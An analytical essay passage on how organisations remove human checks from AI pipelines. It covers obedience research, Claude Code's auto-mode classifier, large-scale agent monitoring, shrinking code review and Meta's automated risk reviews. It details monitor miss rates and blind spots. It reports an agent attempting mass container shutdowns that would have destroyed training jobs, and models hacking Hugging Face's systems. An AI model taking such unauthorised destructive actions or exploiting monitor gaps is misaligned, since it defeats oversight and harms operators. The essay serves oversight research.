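One objection is that people would still have their political rights. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that considers letting AI agents act through corporations, points out that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Governments could also redistribute the gains from automation. Norway offers some support for this view because it has remained a democracy through decades of large oil earnings. But it was a democracy before it found the oil, and it still needs its citizens' work and taxes. There is not yet an example of what happens to elections in a country where the state needs neither.

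Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, as each change reinforces the next. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight back, as they have often done when technology changed their lives. The expectation of powerful AI might cause major conflict before the technology arrives.

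Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and reply that pressure in one part of society spreads to the others. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. A general strike is a powerful threat when AI does a fifth of a country's work but a weak one when AI does nearly all of it. If Jedlička is right that resistance begins early, people will resist while institutions still need them. His examples show that societies shape technology, but not that opponents of automation would win.

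Another objection, from the Alignment Forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is that the risk of humans losing power is much less convincing if AI systems do what their developers intend. As a guess, the post puts the chance of all humans losing power despite this at about a tenth of the chance of either extreme concentration of power in a few people or a catastrophe caused by AI systems with the wrong goals. It also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, since people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and well-designed AI might do better.

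This objection does little to weaken the "many hands" argument. If a few people held nearly all the power because they no longer needed anyone else's cooperation, the check that cooperation provided would have failed, even though humans were still in charge. Whether better decisions would compensate for that depends on whose interests the AI systems served.

Even while a plan still needs people's work, that need may not limit what the plan does. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their output reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values while people are still doing part of it. An official who forwards whatever an assistant drafts is a mere component, even if the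 office still needs someone in that position.

### How often people refuse

Each of these arguments assumes that people who could refuse sometimes would. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram asked volunteers at Yale University to give a man stronger and stronger electric shocks whenever he answered a question wrongly. The shocks were fake and the man was an accomplice. If a volunteer hesitated, an experimenter urged them to continue. Milgram ran many versions of the experiment, and three are closely relevant to pipelines.

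| Version | Volunteers who continued to the strongest shock |
|---|---|
| The volunteer gave the shocks | 26 of 40 |
| The volunteer did a supporting task while someone else gave the shocks | 37 of 40 |
| Two other people, both actors, refused to go on in front of the volunteer | 4 of 40 |

The supporting task most closely resembles an operator's position in a pipeline. The volunteers who did it could hear what was happening and could have protested or left, but nearly all stayed to the end. A worker who carries out one step for an AI agent usually knows much less about the consequences than they did.

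Seeing others refuse had the largest effect, which would help the "many hands" argument if it is reliable. One refusal could lead to more, so my earlier calculation, which treated people's choices as independent, would understate the chance of a mass refusal. It would also overstate the chance of a first refusal in a group where everyone else obeys. In a 2009 study, the psychologist Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment and found a much weaker effect. He stopped at 150 volts to protect the participants, and 70% were ready to go further, compared with 63% of those who had first seen one person refuse, a difference small enough to be chance. Two refusals may be much more persuasive than one, or the effect may be smaller than Milgram's result suggests.

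Milgram's results have other weaknesses. Some volunteers doubted that the shocks were real, and the experimenter did not always keep to the script. The volunteers were also strangers in a laboratory for about an hour, whereas soldiers and officials have careers, colleagues and families to consider.

In July 1942, the commander of a German police battalion in occupied Poland ordered his roughly 500 men to murder the Jews of the village of Józefów. He said that any of the older men who did not feel able to do it could step aside, and about a dozen did. Although the men knew the plan and had been offered a way out, the battalion shot about 1,500 people that day. The historian Christopher Browning, who studied the battalion, concluded that pressure to conform was an important reason why most of them took part. Everyone in the organisation was human, and enough of them were willing to replace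 those who refused.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies run by humans have committed genocide. They argue that these systems still needed people, which left people some influence and meant that systems eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. This dependence limits how long such a system can last, but it may do nothing to protect the people the system kills in the meantime.

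Refusing to do the work has sometimes stopped a plan. In August 1991, Soviet officials trying to seize power planned an assault on the Russian parliament building in Moscow. Members of the special forces declined to attack, and the coup collapsed within three days. Thousands of people had gathered around the building, so the soldiers could see whom they would have to kill. Their commanders could talk to one another and learn that others were also reluctant. The plotters also had little time to find replacements.

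An AI agent that gives errands to strangers can remove most of these advantages, because each worker does a small supporting task, sees no victim and never meets the others. In one of Milgram's experiments, only about a fifth of volunteers continued to the end when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, which is some reason for hope. An agent that sends instructions by text may have even less authority, but it also needs less if the errand looks harmless and pays well. A marketplace could restore some of the lost advantages by showing workers how many people had already turned down the same errand, and why.

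## Why do organisations take human checks out?

A person can refuse a dangerous request only if the organisation still brings it to them. Organisations that use AI agents have recently stopped bringing requests to people at many steps. Ngo predicted that efficiency would push people out, and it played a large part. But some users had also found ways around the checks long before any company removed them.

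### How Claude Code stopped asking

Claude Code users can write allow-rules, which let certain kinds of command run without asking for approval. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written one for shell commands, and that this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. About 5% of users allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because an agent can write a Python program that deletes files or sends them elsewhere.

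About 62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the setting that skips all prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in that setting. Users with a rule that let Python run without asking still got prompts for other commands, but the programs that could do the most damage ran without a prompt.

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which its classifier replaces permission prompts. *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as an opt-in research preview and recommended it for isolated environments, where an agent can do little harm. Auto mode became Claude Code's default on 14 August, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. It gave enterprise customers more time so that their administrators could review the change first.

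Anthropic says that team and enterprise customers who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). It does not explain how it made the comparison, and the adopters may already have been more productive. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on the company's website, that Claude also works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default.

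### How the classifier decides

Anthropic explains that many actions never reach the classifier. Reading and searching files go ahead because they can't change anything. Auto mode also allows edits to files inside the project, because programmers can inspect and undo them with version control, software that records every change. Commands that match a narrow rule written by the user go ahead too, but auto mode suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program. The classifier handles the rest, including most shell commands, visits to websites and changes outside the project.

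The classifier is a Claude model. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous. Anthropic also withholds the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker could have planted instructions. The classifier checks each action against a list of things to block, considers exceptions, and looks for evidence that the user authorised the action. A question such as "Can we fix this?" does not count as authorisation.

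The software that replaced human approval makes a quick first pass, which errs towards blocking and flags 8.5% of ordinary actions. The model then reasons at greater length about the flagged actions, which cuts the false alarm rate to 0.4%. The second pass also raises the share of risky actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, a difference of about five of the 52 risky actions from real sessions. Still, Anthropic accepted more misses in return for fewer interruptions, so the pressure that led to the removal of human approval also affected the software.

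When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and the user has to decide. If the program has no way to ask anyone, it ends instead. This rule doesn't stop dangerous actions that the classifier approves, because it counts only blocks.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Because only the user knows what they meant, a short question about their intention might catch some of these misses, even if a prompt showing the raw command would not.

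Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes infrastructure changes themselves. To do that, users have to realise beforehand that a session will involve such changes, but the agent may introduce one halfway through.

### More requests than people can read

Running many agents gives a company a simpler reason to stop asking people. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September 2026, describes how the company monitors its own agents. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

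Suppose each of the company's 30,000 agents asked for approval once an hour and a careful review took two minutes. The reviews would take 60,000 minutes every hour, so 1,000 people would have to be reviewing at all times. If each reviewer worked 40 hours a week, the company would need about 4,200 of them.

One request an hour would be a low estimate if the agents had to ask about every decision. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitoring covered more than 1 billion agent decisions in August, or about 45 an hour for each of 30,000 agents. Checking each decision for two minutes would keep about 45,000 people busy at every moment of the month.

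Anthropic uses software to check these actions before they run. In August it blocked about 1 in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 actions. At two minutes each, people could read all of these in about 700 hours, a month's work for four or five people. A separate system examines the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people receive about 50 of the most serious cases.

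One full-time reviewer could spend most of an hour on each of those 50 cases, so fatigue need not be a problem. The weak point is the software's ranking. If the software could not distinguish a dangerous transcript from the other flagged ones, that transcript would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching a person.

### A company that doubled its output

Human review can also shrink without anyone deciding to abolish it. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. Among the 564 developers active for at least three months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. The researchers' main estimate of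 the effect of AI use is lower, at 1.46 times, because other things at the company changed in the same period.

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61. The shares in the table overlap because a person and an AI system can review the same change.

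| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because the total number of changes tripled, people commented on about two thirds more changes than before. But the number of changes no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold, and their share rose from 11% to 32%. Late in the study, the company also began approving some changes automatically.

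Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, nor were they more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Perhaps the missing reviews would have caught little. Reviewers had approved half of all changes without comment from the start, although a reviewer can read carefully and find nothing to say. Or the damage may take longer to appear, since these measures miss undiscovered security holes and code that nobody understands any more.

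*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests people had made with AI in open-source projects received no review or comment from anyone else. Many companies may therefore reach the same position as this one without setting a target.

### When the people who want to launch decide who checks

*Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, describes internal documents on Meta's plan to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A mistake in these assessments can affect millions of people. Human reviewers had conducted almost all of them, judging whether a new feature could violate privacy, harm children or spread misleading content, and the company could not release an update to billions of users until they approved it. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire, receive an "instant decision" listing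 risks and requirements, and then verify for itself that it had met the requirements.

The plan also gave product teams the decision about when to ask for a manual review, which was still available for projects with new risks. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that the company judges these teams partly on how quickly they launch products, and that most of their members are not privacy experts. Such a team has a reason to regard its own project as routine. By contrast, Claude Code's approval gate prompted the programmer automatically.

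Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that it audited them. The documents, however, described Meta as considering automation in areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complained of "unfortunate mischaracterizations" by NPR and denied that the changes were about replacing human reviews.

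Both accounts could be partly true. Meta could keep all its reviewers but have them check a much smaller share of launches, just as the software company had more people reviewing code while a growing share of changes went unread. To judge the effect, outsiders would need to know how many risky projects people reviewed before and after the change.

### Which decisions people keep in AI research

Drexler expected people to give up fast, tactical decisions and keep strategic ones. AI research is a hard test of this expectation, because AI companies are racing each other and can use their own best models.

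According to Mint, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. At the "leads" level, Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises it, corrects its course and approves the output. Anthropic says no measured part of the work has reached the next level, where AI operates without people. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that people still set its research priorities.

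Outsiders can only partly check such figures. Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access to internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

The division of labour appears to fit Drexler's prediction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes people setting the goal and Claude working out the method, and finds Claude still much weaker at choosing goals. In one project, Claude agents investigated whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong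 model could achieve, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

The line between tactics and strategy may move. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and had Claude models suggest the next step instead. A separate Claude model that could see how the session turned out preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64% for its best model in April 2026. The comparison favours the models, because Anthropic selected moments when the person had chosen badly and used a Claude model as the judge. But if the improvement is real, people are losing their advantage in decisions between carrying out an experiment and choosing a research programme.

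Small decisions can also have large consequences. In one session at Anthropic, an agent tried to shut down processes across about two thousand containers, the isolated units in which the company's programs run, and queued deletions that would have destroyed running training jobs. The classifier blocked the attempt. This was not a strategic decision, and a person might have had only seconds to consider it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, add that a flaw in research code can carry over into a trained model, where it is hard to repair and may be impossible to detect.

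People may still make the strategic decisions while depending on AI systems for everything they know about them. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he "barely" looks at raw code any more and that researchers increasingly rely on models "even to perceive the world". They also point out that Claude can "lead" a task under this definition without the supervisor understanding the result. Someone who approves a research direction based on an AI-written summary of AI-run experiments has the authority Drexler wanted them to keep, but depends on the summary to notice a bad direction.

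Ngo asked what a company gains from a chief executive who adds nothing. Anthropic says its researchers contribute judgement about which problems matter and which results to trust, but suggests that AI systems may develop this judgement too. It also expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. A company racing its competitors would then have a strong incentive to remove that review.

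### What brings people back

Accidents can slow the removal of human checks. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A pause works even if nobody can tell which of an agent's actions are dangerous. But the company loses time to its rivals, and OpenAI's pause came after the break-in.

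Anthropic has not reinstated approval of each action, but it plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. The evaluators would verify safety practices and report incidents, which could expose a weak monitoring system, but their role would not include stopping an agent's individual commands.

People return to checking particular actions when they are responsible for them. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, found approval prompts tedious, but the company considered skipping them too dangerous for security and legal reasons. Before auto mode existed, he built a tool that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person, according to Vorwerck. He now uses auto mode for all his own code but checks each review that Claude writes of a colleague's work before it goes out. An engineering manager at Garner Health has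 stopped auto mode from approving messages to other people.

Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, leaves auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and verifies each action by hand. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he told Vorwerck. A vendor chose these customers, so they may not be typical, but they all kept a check where an error would reach other people and the engineer would have to answer for it. Engineers would not face the same pressure over an anonymous leak.

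Law can preserve a human check in some places but not others. According to documents seen by Allyn and Bond, Meta planned to leave decisions about products and data for European Union users with its Irish headquarters, so those users might be partly insulated from the planned automation of reviews. In the United States, Meta required privacy reviews because of an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, according to current and former employees, but it evidently still planned to automate many of them.

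Bodkin and colleagues propose a check for research that people no longer read line by line. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and question the people responsible, who would have to explain it without help from AI. They would need to understand the design and how the code behaves, but not the inner workings of the trained model, which nobody fully understands. If they failed, development of that work would stop until they could explain it, and after repeated failures the team would lose its authority to release anything.

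Auditors would examine only a sample of projects, so the audits could require only modest resources. If a team understood only 70% of its projects, auditing ten at random would reveal at least one it didn't understand about 97% of the time. No AI developer is known to have adopted such a rule. A team that understands its work may also still want to release something dangerous. Bodkin and colleagues also expect audits to make staff more careful, but the evidence they cite is the experiment in which making pilots accountable had no significant effect.

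### Replacing a weak check and removing the last one

Removing a human check does not by itself catch additional dangerous actions, but it can make a pipeline safer if something better replaces it, if reviewers use the saved attention for decisions they can judge, or if managers stop taking risks they took because they believed somebody was checking.

Claude Code had a strong replacement for human approval, at least on Anthropic's figures. The classifier missed 11% of the planted commands and testers missed 86.4%, so agents could attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous actions before more succeeded than under human approval. If customers do 25% more work, far fewer dangerous actions succeed than before. If dropping approval leads a company to run ten times as many agents, about 27% more succeed, despite the better check. People could never have approved each action of 30,000 agents,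 so some of that growth probably depends on removing human approval.

The replacement also has to fail in different ways from the system it checks. The classifier is a Claude model that checks Claude, and at the software company, AI reviewers check code that is now about 90% AI-written. An attentive person may be the only participant without the model's blind spots.

At Nuro, agents work overnight and engineers review the finished pull requests in the morning, so people still check the code if they stop approving each command. At the company that He and colleagues studied, a third of pull requests reached the shared code with no human review. An organisation could justify dropping approval of each command by pointing to the review at the end, and later justify dropping that review by pointing to the software that checks each step. Each decision would sound reasonable, but together they would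 leave no human check. A morning review also comes too late if an agent posted a confidential file online during the night.

Before removing its reviewers, an organisation could find out what they contribute by giving people a random sample of changes that the software had approved, with enough time to read them properly. If 300 such changes contained no serious problem that the reviewers could find, the true rate of serious problems would probably be below 1%. At 20 minutes per change, the test would take 100 hours. It would miss dangers as rare as 1 in 10,000, so the organisation would have to plant some examples of those itself.
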